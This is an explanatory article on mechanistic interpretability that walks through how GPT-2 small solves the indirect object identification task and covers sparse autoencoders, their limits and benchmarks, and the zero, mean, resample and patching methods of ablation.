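# Combining sparse autoencoders, ablation and attention analysis to explain what a language model does

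## How a transformer computes, and what an explanation must cover

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Engineers specify how a language model learns but not what it learns, so the finished model is a set of numbers, often billions, with no explanation of what they do. Researchers try to work out what the internal quantities represent and which of them produce a given answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's roots to studies of small networks in the 1980s and earlier. Most current work concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

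Researchers do much of this work with three kinds of tools. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an internal vector as a sum of a few recognisable parts, give evidence of what a layer represents. Ablation and patching remove or replace a component and measure the effect on the output. Attention analysis tracks how information moves from one word to another. Using any of these tools requires a basic understanding of how a transformer works.

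### One prompt, from words to scores

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used prompts like this in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers.

A fixed procedure first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This prompt has fourteen, counting the comma. Each token gets a vector (a long list of numbers), which is the sum of one embedding for the token and another for its position. The vectors for the two Johns therefore start with the same token embedding but different position embeddings.

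That vector is the start of the residual stream at its position. Each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps information unless a later layer deletes it.

In each layer, the attention heads run first. GPT-2 small has twelve per layer. At each position, a head assigns weights that sum to one across that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of what it reads from them to the stream. Its QK circuit sets the weights, and its OV circuit sets what it copies. Only heads move information between positions. The stream at the final "to" starts with no information about Mary, so at least one head must move her name there.

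Next the MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the incoming vector's entries, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities.

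Since every component only adds, the final vector is a sum that one can write out in full:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{l}\sum_{h} a_{l,h} + \sum_{l} m_{l}$$

Here $a_{l,h}$ is what head $h$ of layer $l$ adds at the last position, and $m_l$ is what the MLP of layer $l$ adds there. For GPT-2 small, the sum has 157 terms, one for the embedding, 144 for the heads and 12 for the MLPs. The unembedding is linear, so the logits are also a sum of contributions from these components, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

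Most models normalise the final vector before the unembedding by dividing it by a measure of its spread. That spread depends on all the terms in the sum, but analysts usually treat it as a constant. A more serious limit is that the sum gives only direct contributions. What a head in a late layer adds depends on the outputs of earlier components, so a component that acts by changing what later ones add can have a direct contribution near zero and still be essential to the answer.

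For the Mary prompt, the usual measure of success is the logit difference, the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. If $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and $u_{\text{John}}$ are the columns of the unembedding matrix for the two names, then, with the normalisation held fixed,

$$\text{logit(Mary)} - \text{logit(John)} = x_{\text{final}} \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$$

and each of the 157 terms has its own share. Anything that raises both names equally cancels. This is convenient, because it isolates the choice between Mary and John, but it is also a blind spot: whatever makes the model favour a person's name at all after "gave a drink to" drops out of the measurement. Over 100,000 such prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. That name scored above the other 99.3% of the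 time. Its average probability was only 49%, though, so a good deal of the remainder went to words that are neither name.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Reading the neurons one by one mostly fails to explain what a model is doing, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Knowing that such a neuron was active on the Mary prompt would do little to narrow down what the model had detected there.

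The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activation space that represents one property of the input or of the coming output. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a team at Anthropic trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network kept all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

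Superposition works best when few features are active at once. When features are arranged as the corners of a pentagon, neighbours lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 produces a false reading of cos 72°, about 0.31, on its neighbour. A threshold can filter that out. If the features on both sides are active together, the false reading doubles to 0.62, and a threshold high enough to remove it would also remove many true readings. Even if at most three of 1,000 features are active on any input, there are about 167 million possible combinations. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a regime with far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features. Under those conditions, the features cannot each have their own neuron, so some neurons must be polysemantic.

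The residual stream has even fewer dimensions relative to the information it must carry. Elhage and colleagues note that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

How much this matters in practice is less clear than it was a few years ago. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest set of units that carries subject-verb agreement ("the parents are", "the parent is") in the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 MLP neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, which made neurons comparable to sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output vector, whose individual coordinates have no special status. Arora and colleagues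 instead measured the neurons just after the nonlinear function, and that change alone made the set about a hundred times smaller. Neurons in a small set can still be polysemantic, though, and someone has to work out what each one is doing on the prompt in question.

### Layers at different depths do different work

Transformers also have structure at a much coarser scale. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found it by deleting single layers or swapping neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models (Pythia is a family of open research models). Changes in the middle of the network did surprisingly little harm, leaving the models with 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, but deleting the first layer was catastrophic.

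Lad and colleagues used these results and some further measurements to propose four "stages of inference". In the first, detokenization, the earliest layers assemble words and names from their pieces. In the second, feature engineering, the following layers build up information about the context but make little visible progress towards predicting the next word. In the third, prediction ensembling, which starts about halfway through the model, many neurons that raise or lower the scores of particular words begin to act together. In the fourth, residual sharpening, the last few layers suppress features no longer needed for the prediction.

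Word assembly is the easiest of these to picture. An earlier Anthropic study found neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which the model received as two tokens, "Libert" and "arian". Lad and colleagues found an early attention head in one Pythia model that moves information from the first tokens of a four-token word to its last. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports that some of the process can be seen in the weights without running the model on any text.

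Later work has supported a change near the middle but revised much of the rest. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured how much each layer of Llama 3.1 70B adds relative to the residual stream, and found a sharp drop around the halfway point. They then skipped layers at earlier tokens and measured the effect on predictions at later ones. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on those later predictions, although the same layers mattered a great deal for the token the model was about to produce. So it appears that the first half gathers information that other positions will use, and the second half works mainly on the current prediction. Most of these measurements use only ten maths problems, but the main results recur in other Llama and Qwen models. They also fitted linear maps between the layers of a shallow and a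 deep Qwen model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that a deeper model spreads the same stages over more layers.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, 2025) count three phases instead of four, in models of 410 million to 120 billion parameters. In roughly the first fifth of the layers, attention spreads widely over the text. Then the vector at the first token grows to a thousand or more times its usual size, many heads put most of their attention on that uninformative token, and little information moves between positions. In about the last 15% of the layers, attention becomes sharp and local. They also tested what causes the second phase, which is better evidence that a phase is real than a bend in a curve. When they removed what one early MLP adds at the first token of Llama 3 8B, the oversized vector never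 formed and heads no longer concentrated on that token.

The early and late ends of the 2024 account have needed the most revision. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) converted intermediate vectors into word predictions and found that the early predictions are mostly very common words. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up over 75% of first-layer predictions, and about 80% of those predictions had changed by the final layer. However, the decoder was trained to match the model's final output, and a decoder that has little information tends to produce common words. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They copied an activation from a sentiment question into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they copied it at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it past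 a certain depth.

"Sharpening" now looks like a poor name for what the last layers do. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories to complete with a word such as "daughter". From about two-thirds of the way up, the intermediate vectors decoded to family words with high probability. But in the final layers of almost every model, the prediction spread out again. Lad and colleagues had already seen something similar in some Pythia models.

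Most stage boundaries are gradual, and where they fall depends on what one measures. The size of layer contributions changes at about half depth, and the readability of the answer changes at about two-thirds. The last phase described by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues starts at 85% depth, but the growth in vector size that leads up to it begins at 40 to 60%. Their middle phase, however, starts abruptly at a fixed layer in each model. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) suggests that gated attention, an architectural variant that regulates the flow of information at every layer, may reduce the need for a separate middle phase.

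Stages are also averages over many tokens, so a single prompt may not match them fully. On the IOI prompt, the heads that write the name at the final position are in the tenth and eleventh of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, about where one would expect the output to form. But they are attention heads, and at that depth MLPs contribute more than attention on average.

### Three questions about one answer

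A full explanation of why GPT-2 small answers "Mary" has to cover what the model represents, which of those representations affect the output, and how the information reached the place where it had its effect. An answer to one of these questions is easily mistaken for an answer to another. For years, researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a layer's activations to see what information they could recover. As Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a successful probe shows that information is present but not whether the model uses it.

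The right answer depends on John having appeared twice, and the embedding represents the name at the second "John". But the heads that detect the repetition mostly pass on the position where the name first appeared, a signal closer to "avoid the name in fourth place" than to "avoid John". Wang and colleagues tested this with altered prompts that separated the repeated name from the position of its first occurrence. Both affected the later heads, but position had the larger effect. Altering the position information in the output of the repetition-detecting heads did at least 88% as much damage as intervening on the later heads that rely on them. Swapping in a different name at the same position did less than 8% as much.

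Tests of use, such as ablation, can also mislead. Three heads do most of the copying of "Mary" to the final position, but when Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which do not normally do this job, took over. The 5% drop correctly measures the effect of the ablation on the model's output, but it understates how much the three heads contribute in the intact model.

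Attention patterns show which tokens a head takes information from, but not how the head affects the output. The three copying heads attend strongly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. Two other late heads also attend to the names, but they lower the score of whatever name they attend to. The attention weights don't distinguish the two groups. Studying the copying heads alone also doesn't explain why they favor Mary over John. That preference comes from heads one to three layers earlier, which contribute little to the scores directly but change where the copying heads attend.

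## What a layer represents, read with sparse autoencoders

Halfway through GPT-2 small, the residual stream at the final "to" of the Mary prompt is a list of 768 numbers. If the model already encodes that a person's name should come next, superposition will have spread that information across many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the list using a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers train the SAE on activations from an already trained model, without labels, and then try to work out what each direction represents.

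### From an activation to features and back

The encoder computes a score for every feature in the dictionary. Each score is the dot product of the activation $x$ with the feature's encoder row $e_i$, plus a bias $b_i$. A selection rule turns the scores into coefficients $z_i$, most of which are zero. The decoder then adds up the directions $d_i$ of the selected features, weighted by their coefficients:

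$$p_i = e_i \cdot x + b_i, \qquad z = \text{select}(p), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Here $c$ is a constant vector and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The difference $x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error.

SAEs differ mainly in how they select active features. ReLU keeps every positive score and sets the rest to zero. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest positive scores. For example, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M that keep 16 of 32,768 features at each token. JumpReLU keeps every score above a threshold learned separately for each feature, so the number of active features can vary from token to token.

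Training adjusts all these numbers over hundreds of millions of activations or more. For a ReLU SAE, the usual loss for one activation is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises the use of features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The second term adds up the coefficients instead of counting the active features, because a count does not change under small adjustments and so has no useful gradient. The directions $d_i$ must have length one. Otherwise training could halve every coefficient and double every direction, which would cut the penalty without reducing the number of active features. TopK needs no penalty, since its rule limits the number of active features. JumpReLU SAEs penalise the count directly, using an approximate gradient.

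In a small example, the activation is $x = (3, 1)$ and three features have directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$. The encoder rows equal the directions, and the biases and $c$ are zero. The scores are 3, 1 and −2.6. TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only the first feature, which gives the reconstruction $(3, 0)$. The error is $(0, 1)$, and its squared length of 1 is a tenth of the activation's squared length of 10. JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 keeps the first two features and reconstructs the activation exactly. The third feature is useful for other inputs. For the activation $(-3, -4)$, its score is 5, and $5 \times (-0.6, -0.8)$ reconstructs the activation exactly.

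The ReLU loss can be lower for a worse reconstruction of the same activation. With $\lambda = 1$, the exact reconstruction has no error but a penalty of 3 + 1, so its loss is 4. Biases of −0.5 would lower the coefficients to 2.5 and 0.5 and the reconstruction to $(2.5, 0.5)$. The squared error is then 0.5 and the penalty 3, for a total of 3.5. Researchers call this lowering of the coefficients shrinkage. Barez and colleagues note that the ReLU version now serves mainly as a baseline.

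Sparsity, in this setting, means the average number of features active per token, often written $L_0$. Most researchers aim for somewhere between 20 and 200. The fraction of variance explained compares the squared error with how much the activations vary around their mean $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

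A value of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always guessing the mean. Allowing more active features usually raises this value but leaves more features to interpret at each token.

### How a feature gets its label

Training produces numbered features without names. To label a feature, researchers collect texts on which it is active and look for what the texts have in common. A language model now does most of this labeling. It reads example passages, proposes a description, and uses that description to predict which passages in a new set activate the feature. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) use the accuracy of these predictions as the interpretability score in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs.

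A feature's effect on output words is another clue to what it represents. With the final normalisation held fixed, a feature's direct contribution to the logit difference on the Mary prompt is $z_i\, d_i \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$. The feature most raises the scores of the words whose columns in the unembedding matrix have the largest dot products with $d_i$.

A label based on activating texts records a correlation. For example, a feature that is active on contracts might be labeled "legal language" but respond to long formal sentences, which contracts also contain. The examples alone may not separate the two. Even a correct description of when the feature is active doesn't show what removing it would change in the model.

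Liu and Deng (2026) tried to explain what a feature does from the weights alone, in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*. They multiplied each feature's encoder row by the model's token embeddings to find which input tokens tend to activate it, and its decoder direction by the unembedding to find which output tokens it promotes. One feature in Gemma 2 9B, for instance, promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". They also multiplied the decoder direction by the query and key weights of the next layer's attention heads. This shows whether a feature changes where its own position attends, or how strongly later positions attend to it.

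Many features don't promote a coherent set of output words. Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens were similar in both spelling and embedding, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. On average, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models met these criteria. That share depends on the cutoffs, but the pattern across layers held when they changed them. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early features met the criteria on the output side, while over half did at the last layer. On the input side, the share started high and was negligible after the first third of the network. An early Llama feature can therefore look meaningless from its list of promoted words even though it responds to a particular input token.

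They checked these readings by removing features while the model ran. In 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than removing a matched control did. Removing features identified from the weights as linked to attention also changed the relevant attention weights much more than removing their controls did. Each test used the prompt on which the feature was most active, though, so the feature's effect on ordinary text may be smaller.

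### Variance that the features leave out

SAEs never reproduce a model's activations perfectly. Li measured public SAEs for small Pythia models and found that they leave between 6 and 22% of the variance unexplained. A larger dictionary reduces the error, with diminishing returns. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, doubling the dictionary each time from 768 features to 98,304. The first doubling cut the mean squared error by 18%, and the last cut it by 6%.

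Some of the variance that an SAE fails to reconstruct comes from features it lacks. The SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had nothing close to it. On text where that feature was active, the smaller SAE's error was 22% higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 13% higher. Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE. An analyst who used only the smaller SAE would see a larger error but no other sign that these features were missing.

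To find out how much the error matters to the model, researchers put the reconstruction back in place of the activation and measure the loss on next-word prediction. SAEBench expresses the result as loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^{*}$ is the loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is the loss with the activation set to zero. The largest SAE from Leask and colleagues scores 0.98. This makes the SAE look better than it is, because zeroing the whole residual stream raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well. If zeroing raised the loss from 3 to 13, an SAE with a score of 0.98 would still raise it to 3.2. The smallest SAE's score drops from 0.92 to 0.88 when the baseline is the average activation instead of zero.

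Dead features, which are almost never active, also waste space in an SAE's dictionary. According to Barez and colleagues, they may make up between 10 and 50% of the features in a poorly tuned SAE. One remedy is to reset them during training, using examples that the SAE reconstructs badly.

### Broad features that split or stop responding

A larger dictionary can split old features into narrower ones as well as add new ones. In an early case that Leask and colleagues recount, a feature for base64 text (binary data written as letters and digits) split into three in a larger SAE, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. This split may simply add useful detail.

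Absorption causes more trouble. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short". But if the "short" direction also includes the "starts with S" direction, the SAE can represent both with one active feature, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The "starts with S" feature then stays inactive on "short", and its label doesn't reveal this exception.

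In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In an SAE with 512 features, the feature for the prefix "a" was active on 96% of inputs that began with "ab" and 88% of those that began with "ap". In an SAE with 2,048 features, those figures fell to 24% and 34%, and separate "ab" and "ap" features were active on most of the rest.

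The same pressure can merge independent properties. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six features are enough, and a blue square uses two of them. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one feature for the blue square. Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions. It split the direction for Einstein into scientists, famous people, Germany and a few others. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Leask and colleagues concluded that no dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, meaning one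 that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

Peng and colleagues are more hopeful. They assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed underlying directions, which they call atoms. They prove that, under certain conditions on the data, an SAE too small to hold every atom still recovers the most common ones, and that larger SAEs keep those and add rarer ones. The intuition is that a single word for "tree beside a pavement" saves effort only until someone has to describe a tree on its own. The proof can't show that real models contain atoms, but it leads to testable predictions. About 70% of the directions in their SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions. The median for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of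 greatest variance, was 1%. The "a" feature also recovered in the largest SAEs.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained kept 35 to 44 features active per token at every dictionary size. Peng and colleagues set the limit on active features at 32 in their smallest SAEs and 128 in their largest. When they gave the small SAEs the higher limit too, the dip in the "a" feature disappeared. Much of the splitting may therefore come from too tight a limit on active features. But a match here means a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, so two matching directions can be up to 46 degrees apart. It is also unclear how well results from whole-text vectors apply to the residual stream at a single token.

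### Different dictionaries from the same activations

Two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same activations in the same order, still learn partly different features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, differing only in their random starting values, on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted how often each feature had a match in the other runs, using the same cutoff of 0.7. About 52% of features were stable, with a match in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%.

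The unstable features matter less than the stable ones. They are active less than half as often, and removing them reduced the quality of the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate. Of the automatic labels for unstable features, 39% mention substrings, compared with 11% for stable features.

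Yet the unstable features, taken together, occupy nearly the same part of activation space in every run, so they are not just noise. That part is smaller than the one the stable features occupy. Similarly, two maps of a flat field can describe the same ground even if one uses north and east as its axes and the other uses north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, while each feature they learned for the plane had only about a one in four chance of reappearing. This shows that SAEs can learn different directions within the same space from run to run, but not that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

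The selection rule affects stability as well. These are some of the results from Gerasimov and colleagues on the same layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features in each SAE:

| Selection rule | Features active per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
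| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

ReLU gives by far the most repeatable features but the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU reconstructs almost as well as TopK and has about a third as many unstable features. Longer training helps only up to a point. With TopK, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. A better remedy was to pool the features from several runs, start a new SAE from the ones that recurred most often, and train it briefly. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. With only one SAE, it is safer to treat a rare feature that responds to a word fragment as provisional until it also appears in a second run.

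### Features in a network that has learned nothing

One way to check any interpretability method is to try it on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing to interpret. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of many sizes in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, SAEs trained on the random models had interpretability scores and reconstruction metrics similar to those of SAEs trained on the trained models.

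Even a network with random weights turns the same token into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on "the" or on commas, and a language model can label it correctly. The label then describes a regularity already present in the text. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned to compute.

Stability across seeds is a better test of a feature than its label score. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though the features could still get high label scores. Stability makes a feature more credible, but it doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

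### SAEBench and Gemma Scope 2

For years, developers judged a new SAE design mostly by how well it could reconstruct activations at a given sparsity. SAEBench adds tests closer to how people want to use SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, compared them mostly on Gemma 2 2B, and scored them on eight measures. These include loss recovered, the accuracy of automatic labels, absorption, and sparse probing, which checks whether one or a few features can identify a known concept such as sentiment.

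The remaining four test whether changing some features alters one thing and leaves others alone. One checks whether changing the features for "Paris" can make the model place the city in Japan while still giving its language as French. Another removes a few features to stop a profession classifier from relying on gender. A related test removes the features for one class and checks that classifiers for other classes still work. The last checks whether dangerous biology knowledge can be suppressed without losing other knowledge.

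SAEs that reconstructed activations better did not reliably do better on other measures. The clearest example is the Matryoshka SAE, which trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, so that the first few features have to reconstruct the activation on their own. This protects broad features from absorption. At the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of the eight measures, despite reconstructing less well than TopK SAEs. As dictionaries grew, absorption worsened in every other design, but only slightly in this one. The advantage on the gender test did not appear in the much smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents the tested concepts less well. No level of sparsity was best for everything, though 50 to 150 active features was a fair compromise.

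Few researchers train their own SAEs for large models, so public collections matter a lot. Google DeepMind released one of the main collections, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025. The technical paper *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The collection also includes transcoders, which imitate what an MLP computes, and some models that span several layers. The SAEs use Matryoshka training, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that each SAE for a base model also has a version fine-tuned for the chat model, and that the team has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

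### What one layer leaves open

An SAE of this kind describes one vector, at one layer and one token. Suppose it finds a feature for "the next word is Mary" at the final "to", late in GPT-2 small. The three copying heads may have written that information, or their backup heads may have written it if those three were ablated. The SAE's only input is the sum of everything written so far, so it can't distinguish these cases. The feature also doesn't show that the name came from the second token of the prompt, or how many layers ago it arrived.

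A feature can have an accurate label and still have no effect on any later component. Multiplying its direction by the unembedding measures only its direct effect on the output, and the attention weights that Liu and Deng examined extend the analysis by only one layer. Later layers can also combine features in ways that their separate effects don't predict. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, removed different subsets of the 16 most active features on a prompt and measured the change in the model's behaviour. Adding up the individual effects often predicted most of the variation, about 98% for subject-verb agreement in Mistral 7B, but left some of it unpredicted in all 57 settings.

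Training a second SAE on the next layer doesn't by itself show how a feature affects that layer. When Li set one feature's coefficient to zero in pairs of public TopK SAEs, the SAE one layer later selected a different set of features in 74 to 89% of cases. On a test of subject-verb agreement, the features that entered or left the selection added up to a larger change than the actual change in the model's residual stream.

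## What the output depends on, tested by ablation and patching

Researchers test what an answer depends on by ablating or patching components while the model runs and measuring how the output changes. The result of an ablation depends heavily on what replaces the component.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. This is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. A head may write nearly the same vector on every prompt, and later components may depend on that vector as a fixed offset. Wang and colleagues suspected this was why zero ablation gave them noisy results.

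Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), for example, computes a separate average for each token position from 20,000 samples. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output on one other prompt, often chosen at random. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), both methods delete information that varies across the reference prompts and keep information that is the same in all of them.

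A small example shows how far the methods can disagree. Suppose a head's output in some direction is 10.5 on prompts where Mary is the right answer and 9.5 on prompts where John is, for an average of 10. A later neuron subtracts 8 from the head's output in that direction and outputs the result if it is positive. On a Mary prompt, the neuron outputs 2.5.

| Ablation of the head | Head's output | Neuron's output | Drop |
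|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 2.5 | – |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Mean | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Resample, from a John prompt | 9.5 | 1.5 | 40% |

All of these figures are correct. The neuron depends on the head's constant output of about 10, and the effect measured by zero ablation includes that dependence. But that output is the same whichever name is right, so it can't explain why the model prefers Mary.

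A 2026 experiment on Gemma 2 2B shows that the result of ablating a head can depend on the method. The researcher trained an SAE on layer 12, picked out a feature that responds to the second occurrence of a recently repeated word, and ablated the layer's heads one at a time to find the feature's source. Zero-ablating head 3 (L12H3) reduced the feature by 57%, but mean-ablating it raised the feature by 7%, so the apparent link between the two did not hold under both methods. Ablating head 6, however, reduced another feature by about 30% with either method. The experiment covered one layer of one model and did not include resample ablation.

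The result of mean ablation also depends on which prompts are used to compute the mean. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, Peter gave a drink to". In every ordinary IOI prompt, one name appears twice, and the model needs this information to answer. Averaging over those prompts would have preserved it.

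Mean and resample ablation can also give different results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether sets of components found on one group of inputs work better on that group than on others. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation and in none under mean ablation. Under zero ablation it vanished, and in two models it reversed. An effect that appears under only one method may come from the replacement values, so it is weak evidence about the components.

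### Patching in both directions

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect. The clean prompt is the usual one, with "Mary" as the right answer. In the corrupted prompt, the second "John" becomes "Mary", so the right answer is "John". Researchers run the model on both prompts and store the activations. They then run it again on one prompt and overwrite a chosen activation with its stored value from the other.

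The logit difference (LD) is Mary's score minus John's in every run. Normalised recovery expresses the patched result as a position between the corrupted run and the clean one:

$$R = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run. If copying one clean activation into the corrupted run raises it to 1.75, the recovery R is (1.75 + 3.5) / 7 = 0.75. R is 0 if the patch doesn't change the logit difference and 1 if it fully restores the clean value. Researchers also copy corrupted activations into the clean run. R then starts at 1, and the damage is 1 − R.

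If patching a clean activation into the corrupted run largely restores the answer, that is evidence that the activation is sufficient to bring the answer back, even though the rest of the run uses the corrupted prompt. If patching a corrupted activation into the clean run badly damages the answer, that is evidence that the activation is necessary, meaning the rest of the model can't produce the answer without it.

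Ablation and patching can give different results for the same component. Suppose heads A and B each write 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference is the larger of the two outputs. Ablating either head alone, by substituting its corrupted output, leaves the logit difference at max(0, 4) = 4, while ablating both reduces it to 0. Someone who ablated the heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters. But restoring either head in the corrupted run gives max(4, 0) = 4, a recovery fraction of 1.

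If the logit difference is instead the smaller of the two heads' outputs, corrupting either head brings it to 0, while restoring one head alone recovers nothing. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss components that back each other up, or components that work only together.

Patching also tests only what differs between the two prompts. Both begin "When Mary and John", so swapping the embeddings of those first two names changes nothing, although the model couldn't answer without them. A patch can also be sufficient to restore the answer without showing how the model computes it. For example, restoring the embedding of the one changed word gives a recovery of 1, because it turns the corrupted prompt back into the clean one.

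### How path patching uncovered the IOI circuit

Patching a head changes the input to everything after it, so the measured effect combines all the routes from that head to the output. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to isolate one route, from a sending head to a receiver such as the logits or another head's query. They replace the sender's output with its value on an altered prompt and hold all other heads at their original values, which gives the input the receiver would get if only the direct route had changed. They then give the receiver that input, let the rest of the model run normally, and measure the logit difference.

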